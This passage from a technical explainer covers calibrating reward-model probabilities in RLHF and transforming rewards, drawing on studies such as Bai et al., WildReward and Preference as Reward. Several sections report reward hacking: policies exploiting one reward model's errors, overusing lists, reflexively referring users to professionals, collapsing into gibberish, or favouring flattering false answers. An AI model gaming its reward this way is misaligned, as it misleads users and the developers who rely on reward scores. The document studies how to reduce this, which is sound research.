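The probabilities can stay correct despite the decline in accuracy if the score gaps shrink to match the smaller differences in quality between good responses. Comparisons of whole policies give stronger evidence of miscalibration. As training went on, crowdworkers' preferences between versions of the policy did not match the win rates that the scores predicted.

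Bai and colleagues found similar evidence without collecting new human labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the models. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. The policy had learned to exploit errors specific to that model, which had become overconfident about the policy's responses. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones. The test can miss errors that both models share.

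Any predictor can fail on inputs unlike its training data, so replacing the sigmoid would not prevent this. Bai and colleagues instead collected comparisons on the newest policies and retrained the reward model roughly once a week. To check that the benefit did not come just from having more data, they trained two policies, each using a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One set of comparisons came entirely from the initial models, and the other came equally from the three sources in the table. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixed set.

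## Correcting the probabilities after training

A developer can often correct badly calibrated probabilities without retraining the reward model. The correction is a function that takes a score gap, or a classifier's log-odds, and returns a better probability. The developer needs to fit this function on labeled examples from outside the training data, because a model's score gaps are usually wider on pairs it trained on than on new ones. The developer also needs a second set of unused examples to test the result.

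### Four ways to fit a correction

In the table, z stands for the score gap of a pair or the log-odds from a single-response classifier.

| Method | Procedure on held-out labels | Labels needed | Order of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Divide every z by one number T, chosen to minimize the loss | Fewest, because there is only one number to estimate | Kept |
| Platt scaling | Fit a slope a and an offset b in σ(a · z + b) | Slightly more | Kept if a is positive |
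| Isotonic regression | Sort the examples by z and fit the best step function that never falls | Many more | Never reversed, but different values of z can become ties |
| Histogram binning | Group the examples into bins by z and replace each prediction with the observed share in its bin | Many in every bin | Can reverse between neighboring bins |

Suppose a reward model has a score gap of 2.5 on a group of held-out pairs. The sigmoid predicts that people choose the higher-scored response with probability 0.924, but they do so only 75% of the time. Odds of three to one correspond to log-odds of ln 3, or 1.10, so the developer has to shrink 2.5 to 1.10:

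T = 2.5 / ln 3 = 2.28

The same T then applies to every other gap.

| Score gap | Probability before correction | Probability after dividing the gap by 2.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.608 |
| 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.900 |

A T above 1 pulls all probabilities toward 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away. Accuracy stays the same because no gap changes sign. The precision of the estimate of T depends on the number of labels. If the 75% comes from 500 pairs, its standard error is about 2 percentage points, and T could plausibly be between 1.9 and 2.8.

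Real data contain many different score gaps, so the developer chooses the T with the lowest average comparison loss. A single T may not fit every gap. Suppose half the pairs have a gap of 1.25 and half have a gap of 2.5, and people choose the higher-scored response in 70% of the first group and 75% of the second. The best single T is then 2.02. It predicts 65% for the first group, which is 5 points too low, and 77.5% for the second, which is 2.5 points too high.

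Isotonic regression can match both groups exactly, because it assumes only that the probability never falls as the gap widens. Where the observed share falls as the gap grows, the algorithm merges the neighboring groups and uses their average. For example, it turns shares of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.65 in three equal groups into 0.55, 0.675 and 0.675.

This flexibility has a drawback for preference pairs. Temperature scaling divides each raw score by T, so each response still has a single score, which the softmax over several responses requires. Isotonic regression and histogram binning instead assign a corrected probability to each gap between scores, and a set of scores that produces all of those probabilities may not exist. In the example, the corrected odds for a gap of 1.25 are 2.33. Suppose A leads B by 1.25 and B leads C by 1.25. Any scores that produced those odds for both pairs would give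 A odds of 2.33 × 2.33 against C, a probability of 0.845, but the corrected probability for their gap of 2.5 is 0.75.

Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the curve, but each bin needs enough labels. If 500 pairs are split equally among 30 bins, each bin has about 17 pairs, and its observed share can have a standard error of 12 percentage points. Bins with equal numbers of examples avoid the nearly empty bins that equal-width intervals can produce. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) proves bounds on the error of equal-count bins for any data distribution, even when the same examples are used to set the bin boundaries and estimate the shares.

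### Why pairs need a slope but no offset

Platt scaling has an offset, but for preference pairs that offset has to be zero. If the corrected probability that people prefer response 1 is σ(a · g + b), swapping the two responses changes the gap from g to −g and the probability to σ(−a · g + b). One of the two responses must win, so this has to equal

1 − σ(a · g + b) = σ(−a · g − b).

The two expressions are equal only if b = −b, which means b = 0. Platt scaling then reduces to temperature scaling with a = 1/T.

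With a slope of 1 and an offset of 0.5, a score gap of 1 would give the first response a probability of 0.818. If the order of the responses were swapped, the other response would get 0.378, so the two probabilities would sum to about 1.2. Two responses with equal scores would each have a 62% chance of beating the other when listed first.

If the data always list the chosen response first, a fit can produce a false offset b, because raising b always lowers the loss. The developer should enter each pair in both orders, as when measuring calibration. Temperature scaling is the only method that doesn't need this precaution, because the comparison loss for a pair is the same in either order.

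*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models trained on noisier preference labels had lower calibration error on RewardBench. Noise makes the labels less consistent, which narrows the gaps between the model's scores. Temperature scaling also narrows these gaps, without adding noise to the labels.

The zero-offset argument assumes that the model scores each response separately. A language model that judges both responses in one prompt can favor one position, and dividing by T does not remove that bias. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking Gemma-2-9B for each judgment twice, swapping the responses the second time. The model chose the same response both times in 79.6% of cases, both before and after temperature scaling. The sum of its two probabilities differed from one by an average of 0.191 before scaling and 0.124 after, because scaling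 moved both probabilities closer to 0.5.

### Correcting for the share of toxic texts

A single-response classifier often needs an offset, because its log-odds depend on how common each class was in training. Suppose a toxicity classifier was trained on data in which half the texts were toxic, and a developer uses it where 2% are toxic. The classifier gives a text a 0.90 probability of being toxic. In the training data, toxic texts with that score outnumbered harmless ones 9 to 1. In the new setting, harmless texts are 49 times as common as toxic ones instead of equally common, so the ratio becomes 9 to 49 and the corrected probability is 9/58, or about 0.155.

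In log-odds, the correction is a constant:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[s_new / (1 − s_new)] − ln[s_old / (1 − s_old)],

where s_old and s_new are the shares of toxic texts in training and in use. With shares of 0.5 and 0.02, the constant is ln(0.02/0.98) − 0 = −3.89. It lowers the log-odds from 2.20 to −1.69 and leaves the order of the texts unchanged.

The formula assumes that only the share of toxic texts has changed, and that toxic and harmless texts in the new setting each resemble those in the training data. If people in the new setting write subtler insults, adding a constant to the log-odds isn't enough. The developer can then label a sample from the new setting and use Platt scaling to fit both a slope and an offset. If 2% of texts are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 toxic ones, so the fit takes more labeling than you might expect for two parameters.

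### WildReward and two open reward models

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) fitted a correction to a reward model whose score gaps were not designed to be log-odds. They trained the reward model on about 186,000 responses from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. A language model read each user's next message and rated their satisfaction with the response from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward model predicts three probabilities: that a response exceeds level 1, that it exceeds level 2 and that it exceeds level 3. Its score is one plus their sum, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8.

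Scores between 1 and 4 differ by at most 3, so the plain sigmoid cannot give a preference probability above 0.953. Peng and colleagues therefore used σ(a · gap + b), with a slope a and an offset b. They fitted these on half of a set of pairs from the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better. On the other half, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.76%. ArmoRM, an older reward model, had an ECE of 8.81%, but Peng and colleagues do not say whether they also fitted a slope and an offset for it.

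The low figure is good evidence that WildReward's gaps contain usable information about confidence. It is weaker evidence about new uses, because the data for fitting and testing came from the same benchmark. The labels also come from known answers, not from people's choices.

Some uses, such as setting aside uncertain pairs, don't need the correction, because a developer can choose the cutoff from accuracy on held-out pairs. When Peng and colleagues kept only pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half remained, and accuracy on them was 87%. Accuracy on all pairs was 77.0% for the 4-billion-parameter version and 78.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The researchers suggest passing uncertain pairs to a stronger language model or to people.

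Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, needed actual probabilities to study how many labels a company must check to tell a careful annotator from one who sometimes guesses. If 95% of people prefer one response, a label favoring the other is strong evidence of guessing, but if opinion is evenly split, either label is plausible. The number of checks therefore depends on how divided people are, and most data sets have too few labels per pair to show that.

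They estimated it with two open reward models, one for the roughly 83,000 pairs of PKU-SafeRLHF and one for the 77,000 pairs of a Skywork preference collection. Because such models can be overconfident, the researchers corrected their probabilities by histogram binning, dividing half of each data set into 30 bins with equal numbers of pairs. Each bin held about 1,300 to 1,400 pairs, which kept the standard error of its observed share below 1.5 percentage points. On the other half, the corrected probabilities matched the observed shares more closely than the original ones, though the researchers show this only in a plot.

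The corrected probabilities for PKU-SafeRLHF were mostly near 0.5, while those for Skywork were further from it, so an expert would have to check far more PKU labels than Skywork labels to judge an annotator. With the uncorrected, overconfident probabilities, the same calculation would have given too small a number of labels to check. Held-out data matter here because if a model trained on the pairs used for binning, its corrected probabilities will still be too confident on new pairs. This may affect Skywork, whose developers released both the reward model and the preference collection.

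### Models that score steps of reasoning

Developers often read a process reward model's score for a partial solution as the probability that a language model will finish the solution correctly. This probability is easier to check than a human preference, because a developer can have the language model complete the same partial solution many times and count the correct answers.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2025) did this with eight completions for every step. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, then the best small open model on a benchmark of process reward models, and found that it usually overestimated the chance of success. The errors were largest for weak solvers and hard problems.

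To correct them, the team generated solutions to 500 questions from the MATH training set and retrained a small part of the reward model on the observed success rates. The new output layer estimates the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. For the 10% quantile, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate, so the output settles at a value that the true probability should exceed about 90% of the time. The table gives the ECE before and after the correction, using the 50% quantile as the estimate. MATH500 resembles the questions used for the correction, while the 60 AIME competition problems are harder.

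| Language model solving the problems | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen, 7 billion | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The AIME results need some caution because the small Llama model solves only 0.4% of these problems in one attempt, so a reward model could get an ECE near zero by always predicting failure. Park and colleagues also report a version of the ECE that gives every bin equal weight. By that measure, the error for the small Llama model on AIME fell from 0.492 to 0.131, but the error on MATH500 rose slightly for two of the six solvers.

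Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning reduced the errors less than retraining did. They often helped with weak solvers, whose success the model overestimated almost everywhere, but typically failed on AIME. All three methods adjust a score without using the text that was scored, so an easy problem and a hard one with equal scores get the same correction. The retrained model can use the type of question and the position of the step.

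The correction matters when a developer uses the probability to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up. This gives 7 attempts for p = 0.5 and 44 for p = 0.1. Park and colleagues applied the formula to MATH500 with a limit of 64 attempts, and let the original reward model choose the best one. For the small Llama model, the uncorrected probabilities led to about one attempt per problem and an accuracy of 22.8%. The corrected ones led to an average of 41 attempts and 46.2%, close to the 47.6% from always using 64. Some of the extra attempts came from deliberate caution, because the corrected version used the 10% estimate instead of the middle one.

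### Errors that one fit hides, and fits that age

A single correction can be right on average but wrong for every type of prompt. Suppose half the pairs with a gap of 2.5 are about mathematics, where people choose the higher-scored response 90% of the time, and half are about poetry, where they do so 60% of the time. The overall share is 75%, so T is again 2.28 and every pair gets a probability of 0.75. The measured ECE is zero, although each prediction is off by 0.15. Fitting T separately would give 1.14 for mathematics and 6.17 for poetry. A developer can find such errors by checking calibration within each prompt type, if each has enough labels.

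A fitted T also becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Suppose the policy improves until its responses are so hard to tell apart that people choose the higher-scored one in only 65% of pairs with a gap of 2.5. The correct T is now 4.04, but the old T still gives a prediction of 75%. Developers who collect new comparisons during training, as Bai and colleagues did, can use some of them to refit T.

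Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error for models that score reasoning steps:

predicted success − success of the new policy = (predicted success − success of the old policy) + (success of the old policy − success of the new policy)

If the model predicts 0.85 for a partial solution that the old policy completes 80% of the time and the new one 30% of the time, the total error for the new policy is 0.55. Of that, 0.05 comes from the reward model's training and 0.50 from the change of policy. In tests on problems with images, errors centered on zero when the policy and the kind of problem stayed the same. With a weaker policy, predictions were too high, especially on unfamiliar problems.

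Qiao and colleagues combine several reward models. They first train a small network on held-out success counts to weight the models by their reliability for a given partial solution. They then multiply each model's weight by e^(−r/β₂), where r is its predicted success and β₂ sets the degree of caution, and rescale the weights to sum to one. With two equally weighted models that predict 0.8 and 0.4, and β₂ at 0.4, the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.51. They report more accurate estimates across several benchmarks. However, the result can never be lower than the lowest prediction, so if all the models overestimate success in the same way, the method can't replace new measurements on the current policy.

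### Training on the share of votes

A developer with several labels per pair can address the cause of overconfidence by training on the share of annotators who chose each response. Li and colleagues compared this approach with temperature scaling, using language models that judge two responses and write a probability as text. They collected ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs and trained the models to write the share of votes for the second response. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered as a different randomly chosen persona each time, so the vote shares represented a simulated population.

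Another experiment also used 50,000 votes, but with one vote on each of 50,000 pairs. The judge was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the probability it writes and y is 1 if the vote went to the second response and 0 otherwise. If 70% of voters prefer the second response, the average reward is highest at p = 0.7, so the judge can learn the share of voters who prefer a response from single votes if it sees many similar pairs.

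The test used 1,000 other pairs with ten votes each. Squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the share of votes, and agreement is how often the judge favored the majority's choice.

| Judge | Method | ECE | Squared error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Original logits | 0.129 | 0.116 | 80.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.084 | 80.7% |
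| Gemma-2-9B | Training on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reinforcement learning on single votes | 0.088 | 0.076 | 87.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original logits | 0.210 | 0.178 | 73.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Temperature scaling | 0.153 | 0.117 | 74.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Training on vote shares | 0.134 | 0.114 | 82.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning on single votes | 0.102 | 0.089 | 85.8% |

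For Gemma, temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE and produced probabilities closer to the vote shares than training on those shares did. For Qwen, training on the shares was better on both measures. Training has the clearest advantage in agreement with the majority, which temperature scaling can hardly change. Li and colleagues attribute the strong results with single votes to the greater variety of prompts. This suggests spending a fixed labeling budget on more pairs rather than more votes per pair.

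The comparison may understate what vote shares can do for an ordinary reward model. When a judge learns to write "0.7" as text, the loss doesn't treat "0.6" as a smaller mistake than "0.1". A model with a scoring head can use the share directly in the comparison loss, which penalizes larger errors more. Li and colleagues also tested their judges on 1,000 pairs that three people had each labeled, but measured only agreement with the majority and related accuracy scores. Their experiments therefore don't show how well judges trained either way predict how real people's opinions divide.

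## Using probabilities instead of raw scores as the reward

A developer can also use the probabilities computed from score gaps to train the policy. With a single reward model, converting scores to probabilities doesn't change the result of best-of-N sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores.

Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences. With the usual penalty of weight β, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(u/β), where π₀ is the starting model and u is the reward, so training multiplies the odds of response 1 against response 2 by

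e^((u₁ − u₂)/β).

An increasing transformation keeps the sign of u₁ − u₂ but changes its size, and so changes the policy.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) describes the common rewards as different functions of p, the probability that people prefer the response to a reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the raw score is the log-odds of p plus a constant. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that a related method, IPO, uses p itself. The table shows how much the better of two responses gains relative to the other when β is 1.

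| Reward | Formula | p of 0.1 against 0.01 | p of 0.9 against 0.5 | p of 0.999 against 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | log-odds of p | 11.0 times | 9.0 times | 10.1 times |
| Log-probability | log p | 10.0 times | 1.8 times | 1.01 times |
| Probability | p | 1.09 times | 1.49 times | 1.01 times |

Zhang and Ranganath prove that, without the penalty, all three rewards have the same best policy under the Bradley–Terry model, and that policy always gives the highest-scoring response. This assumes the policy can find that response, unlike the earlier policy, which had to choose between a cautious answer and a gamble. In their experiments, how well the optimization went predicted performance better than the choice of function did.

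### The log-sigmoid reward

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues derive the log-probability reward from a statement of what training should achieve. The ideal policy writes what the starting model would write, given that the response is good, meaning that people would prefer it to the reference. By Bayes' rule, this policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y).

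A developer could get the same result by sampling from the starting model and keeping each response with probability P(good). Wang and colleagues raise that probability to the power 1/β to make the selection stricter or looser. When β is 1/3, the probability is cubed, so a response is as likely to be kept as three independent judges are to all call it good.

Reinforcement learning produces π₀(y|x) · e^(u/β). The two expressions match if e^u = P(good | x, y), so the reward has to be the logarithm of that probability. For a preference-trained model, P(good) is σ(r − r_ref), which gives

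u = log σ(r − r_ref).

For a single-response classifier, the same argument gives log σ(z), where z is the log-odds of the desired class, and no reference is necessary.

Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. Their raw score gaps to the reference are 4.60 and 6.91. With β at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by e^2.31, or about 10. Training on the log-sigmoid reward multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or 1.01. Lowering β to 0.1 raises these factors to about 11 billion and 1.09. Wang and colleagues argue that people would see little difference between two such responses if the reference is already good, and that a learned reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably.

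This reward behaves almost like the raw score when the score is low and levels off when it is high, as the log-probability from a toxicity classifier does. The policy therefore gains more from improving poor responses than from improving good ones.

Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid reward on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, using reward models with 220 million parameters, and repeated the training with several penalty weights so they could compare policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. The log-sigmoid reward did better at every distance, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 model prompted to act as a judge. Its policies produced fewer responses with very low scores and fewer with very high scores.

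The very high scores were often a sign of *reward hacking*, in which a policy learns to produce responses that score well without being better. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores increasingly wrote their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores kept telling users to see a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Both patterns were much less common with the log-sigmoid reward.

The improvement required both the reference score and the log-sigmoid. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, because it cancels in u₁ − u₂. Using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference score of zero did worse than using the raw scores, because each prompt has its own offset and the reward levels off too early for some prompts and too late for others.

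### Combining several reward models

When a developer adds up scores from several reward models, the transformation can even change which response best-of-N sampling picks. Wang and colleagues give an example with two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Response | Probability of being good on the first property | Probability of being good on the second | Sum of raw score gaps | Probability of being good on both |
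|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The raw sums are equal, so training on them would not favor either response. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so adding the log-sigmoid rewards gives log(0.90 × 0.90) for the balanced response and log(0.45 × 0.99) for the lopsided one. With β at 1, training raises the odds of the balanced response over the lopsided one by a factor of 1.8.

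The product equals the probability that a response is good on both properties only if the two judgments are independent for a given prompt and response. The reward models can't be used to test this, because each was trained on one property. In the example, the balanced response ranks higher even if the judgments are dependent, since its chance of being good on both is at least 0.80 and the other's is at most 0.45. In other cases, dependence can change the ranking. A response with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 has a product of 0.36, below the 0.405 of a response with 0.9 and 0.45. But if the people who find the first response helpful are the same people who find it harmless, its probability of being good on both is 0.6, and it should rank higher.

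Wang and colleagues tested the sum by counting a response as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The summed log-sigmoid rewards beat the best weighted sum of raw scores, both in PPO training and when choosing the best of up to 191 samples. The advantage already appeared in policies close to the starting model, where there was little reward hacking, so it probably came from combining the scores better. The reference scores replace the weights as the way to balance the two goals. Lowering the reference for helpfulness makes that reward level off sooner, so training puts more emphasis on harmlessness.

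Requiring success on every property is a value judgment. Balashankar and colleagues point out that this requirement heavily penalizes a response for falling short on any one property. A developer who would accept a slightly less polite answer for a much more accurate one may prefer a weighted sum.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) borrows a curve from economics instead of deriving one from probabilities. It leaves the helpfulness score unchanged and replaces a harmlessness score h with log(h + 1) if h is positive and with 2h otherwise. For example, suppose one response scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 on both. Both sum to 2 before the transformation, but afterwards the first totals −1 and the second 1.69.

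With Gemma 2B as the policy and ties excluded, a larger Gemma model preferred the resulting answers to those from a plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. Counting ties as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%. The plain sum gave both scores equal weight, so part of the gain may come just from putting more weight on harmlessness. The threshold, a raw score of zero, is also arbitrary for a model trained on preferences.

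### Preference as Reward

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the probability as the reward. Their method, Preference as Reward, gives each response its predicted win rate against reference responses sampled from the starting model. This win rate is an average of sigmoids, so it always lies between 0 and 1. They used ten references per prompt by default but found that one worked about as well.

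One argument from Fu and colleagues concerns PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. Very large rewards make these predictions harder and the policy's updates erratic. Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − d)², where d is the discount applied to later rewards. At their setting of 0.999, this limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. A simpler argument gives a limit of 0.25, because the preference reward arrives only once, at the end of the response, and a number between 0 and 1 can't have a larger variance than that.

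Another argument for using probabilities is that high scores are the least trustworthy. The reward model's preference probabilities tracked an outside judge's win rates up to about 0.8, but less closely above that. Widening the score gap from 1.39, where the probability is 0.8, to 5 adds 3.61 to a raw reward but only 0.19 to Preference as Reward. Early in training, the policy still resembles the model that wrote the references, so most gaps are near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest and the policy learns fastest.

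In the paper's 2026 revision, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained policies with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, whose length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to favor long answers. They also used it to grade each policy from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

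| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Raw score, clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Raw score, rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

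The policy trained on raw scores had collapsed. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it produced an almost meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms.

The results support limiting the size of the reward more than they support using the sigmoid to do it. Min-max scaling is linear and came within four points of Preference as Reward. Clipping also limits the reward but failed completely, perhaps because its limits rise with the running mean as the policy's scores go up. The sigmoid's advantage was clearer over a second pass through the data, when the win rate fell with min-max scaling but stayed high with Preference as Reward.

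The 0.1% also depends on when training stopped and on the weak penalty, which Fu and colleagues gave a weight of 0.005. In a separate test on raw scores, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, and so did capping the score. They acknowledge that Preference as Reward does little to improve the best checkpoint, the saved version of the policy with the highest win rate. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

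A reward between 0 and 1 can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/β). This is about 22,000 when β is 0.1, but e^200 when β is 0.005, which is no limit in practice. So the bound alone can't have kept the policy near the starting model. The steadier critic and the limited training are more likely explanations.

With Anthropic's helpfulness data, raw-score PPO also collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while Preference as Reward remained stable. For Qwen3-4B-Base, neither reward led to a collapse, and the difference between their results was small. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons by hand and preferred the policy trained with Preference as Reward to the starting model in 70.0% and 71.5% of them, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. They did not check policies trained on raw scores by hand.

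### When the policy will answer more than once

Balashankar and colleagues use a response's rank among samples from the starting model as the reward. Training on the rank itself gives the highest win rate against the starting model for a given penalty, while training on its logarithm can imitate best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N sampling produces a response with probability N · π₀(y|x) · rank^(N − 1), treating ties as negligible, and training on the log-rank leads to a policy proportional to π₀(y|x) · rank^(1/β). These distributions are the same when β = 1/(N − 1), so a β of 1/3 trains the policy to match the starting model's best of four responses with a single response.

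A reward that levels off is unsuitable if the developer plans to sample several answers from the trained policy and keep the best, because one excellent answer among four is worth more than four decent ones. Balashankar and colleagues instead use e^(10 · rank), which rises fastest at the top. It improved best-of-four win rates over the strongest competing method by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization. When attackers retry a prompt until the policy gives a harmful answer, the worst response is the one that matters. A reward that rises fastest at the bottom gave gains of up to 5% in that setting. A larger reward model, rather than people, judged these comparisons.

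### Conflicting results for the log-sigmoid reward

Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid reward reduced reward hacking, while Fu and colleagues found that it did not prevent reward hacking. The studies differ in almost every part of their setups.

| | Wang and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | PaLM 2, smallest size tested | Gemma2-2B |
| Preference data | human comparisons from Anthropic | UltraFeedback, with AI ratings |
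| Reference for helpfulness | 85th percentile, predicted by models trained on 64 samples per prompt | 85th percentile of a normal curve fitted to sampled scores, ten per prompt by default |
| Penalty weight | several, from about 0.02 to 0.14 for helpfulness | 0.005 |
| Policies compared | equally far from the starting model | after one pass through the data |

The penalty is probably the most important difference between the two studies. Wang and colleagues' weakest penalty was four times as strong as Fu and colleagues', and Wang and colleagues needed smaller penalty weights for the log-sigmoid reward than for raw scores to move the policy equally far. Fu and colleagues used one weight for every reward, so they may have compared policies that had moved very different distances.

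The log-sigmoid also has no lower limit. A response 20 points below the reference gets a reward of −20, so the critic may still have to predict extreme values. With the reference at the 85th percentile, most of the starting model's responses fall below it, where the curve most resembles the raw score. This could explain why the log-sigmoid did worse than Preference as Reward under PPO.

The log-sigmoid reward still beat raw scores in both studies. Even in Fu and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with it scored above the starting model on MT-Bench and had an AlpacaEval win rate of 53.8% without the length adjustment. Wang and colleagues did not test the plain probability as a reward, so their results don't show which of the two transformations is better. Finding out would require comparing both across many penalty weights, at equal distances from the starting model.

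### Rewards standardized within a group

Many developers now train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that shifting or rescaling all the rewards therefore has no effect. Doubling the raw scores matters in PPO but not in GRPO. Subtracting the same reference score from every response's score matters in GRPO only if the developer then applies a curve such as the sigmoid.

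In groups of two, standardization always gives the better response 1 and the worse one −1, however wide the gap between their scores, so an increasing transformation has no effect. In larger groups, standardization removes only shifts and changes of scale, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, so part of a nonlinear transformation's effect remains. The table shows two groups of four responses.

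| Score gaps to the reference | Standardized raw scores | Probabilities | Standardized probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 8 | −0.88, −0.56, −0.24, 1.69 | 0.500, 0.731, 0.881, 0.9997 | −1.49, −0.25, 0.55, 1.19 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 0.993, 0.998, 0.999, 0.9997 | −1.64, 0.05, 0.68, 0.91 |

In the first group, the sigmoid still reduces the influence of the response with the extreme score. In the second, the probabilities differ by less than 0.007, which would have little effect under PPO. Dividing by their small standard deviation makes these differences as large as those in any other group, so the policy again learns from score differences that the sigmoid was supposed to suppress.

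*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same effect in language models that recommend items, where the reward is the share of people who named the item. In the paper's worst case, only one response in a group names an item that anyone chose, and a single vote out of 40 can count as much as a unanimous choice. One training run diverged under this scaling, but another model trained successfully with an added control on length. *AlphaBet* (2026) rewarded a forecasting model with scoring rules that are highest, on average, for honest probabilities. Standardizing those rewards made the forecast probabilities too extreme without significantly changing how often the top forecast was right.

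Fu and colleagues' results with GRPO fit this explanation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate with raw scores fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 during training, while Preference as Reward ended near 0.62. For Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit mainly to GRPO having no critic network for large rewards to disrupt. Both explanations could be right, and the experiments do not distinguish between them.

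A developer who wants the size of the reward to matter can use Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. A group of nearly equal probabilities then produces only a small update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares Dr. GRPO with the original.

If a developer adds the rewards from several reward models and then standardizes the total, the reward with the widest spread dominates. *MO-GRPO* (2025) standardizes each reward before adding them, which makes the result independent of their scales. But a high score on one property can still make up for a low score on another, because the rewards are simply added.

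### Responses ranked in the wrong order

No increasing transformation can correct a reward model that ranks responses wrongly. Suppose a flattering but false answer scores 3, a correct answer scores 1 and the reference scores 0. All three rewards are higher for the false answer, and the table shows how much training on each reward raises the odds of the false answer relative to the correct one.

| Reward | False answer | Correct answer | Increase in odds, β = 1 | Increase in odds, β = 0.1 |
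|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3 | 1 | 7.4 times | 485 million times |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.049 | −0.313 | 1.30 times | 14 times |
| Preference as Reward | 0.953 | 0.731 | 1.25 times | 9 times |

The transformed rewards reduce the effect of the mistake, but they still push the policy toward the false answer, and more strongly as the penalty gets weaker. They offer little protection if the two answers score close to the reference, where the sigmoid is steepest. The sigmoid also compresses deserved high scores along with false ones, which reduces the reward for real improvements at the top of the scale. Ranking the two answers correctly requires new information, such as human comparisons between the policy's current answers.
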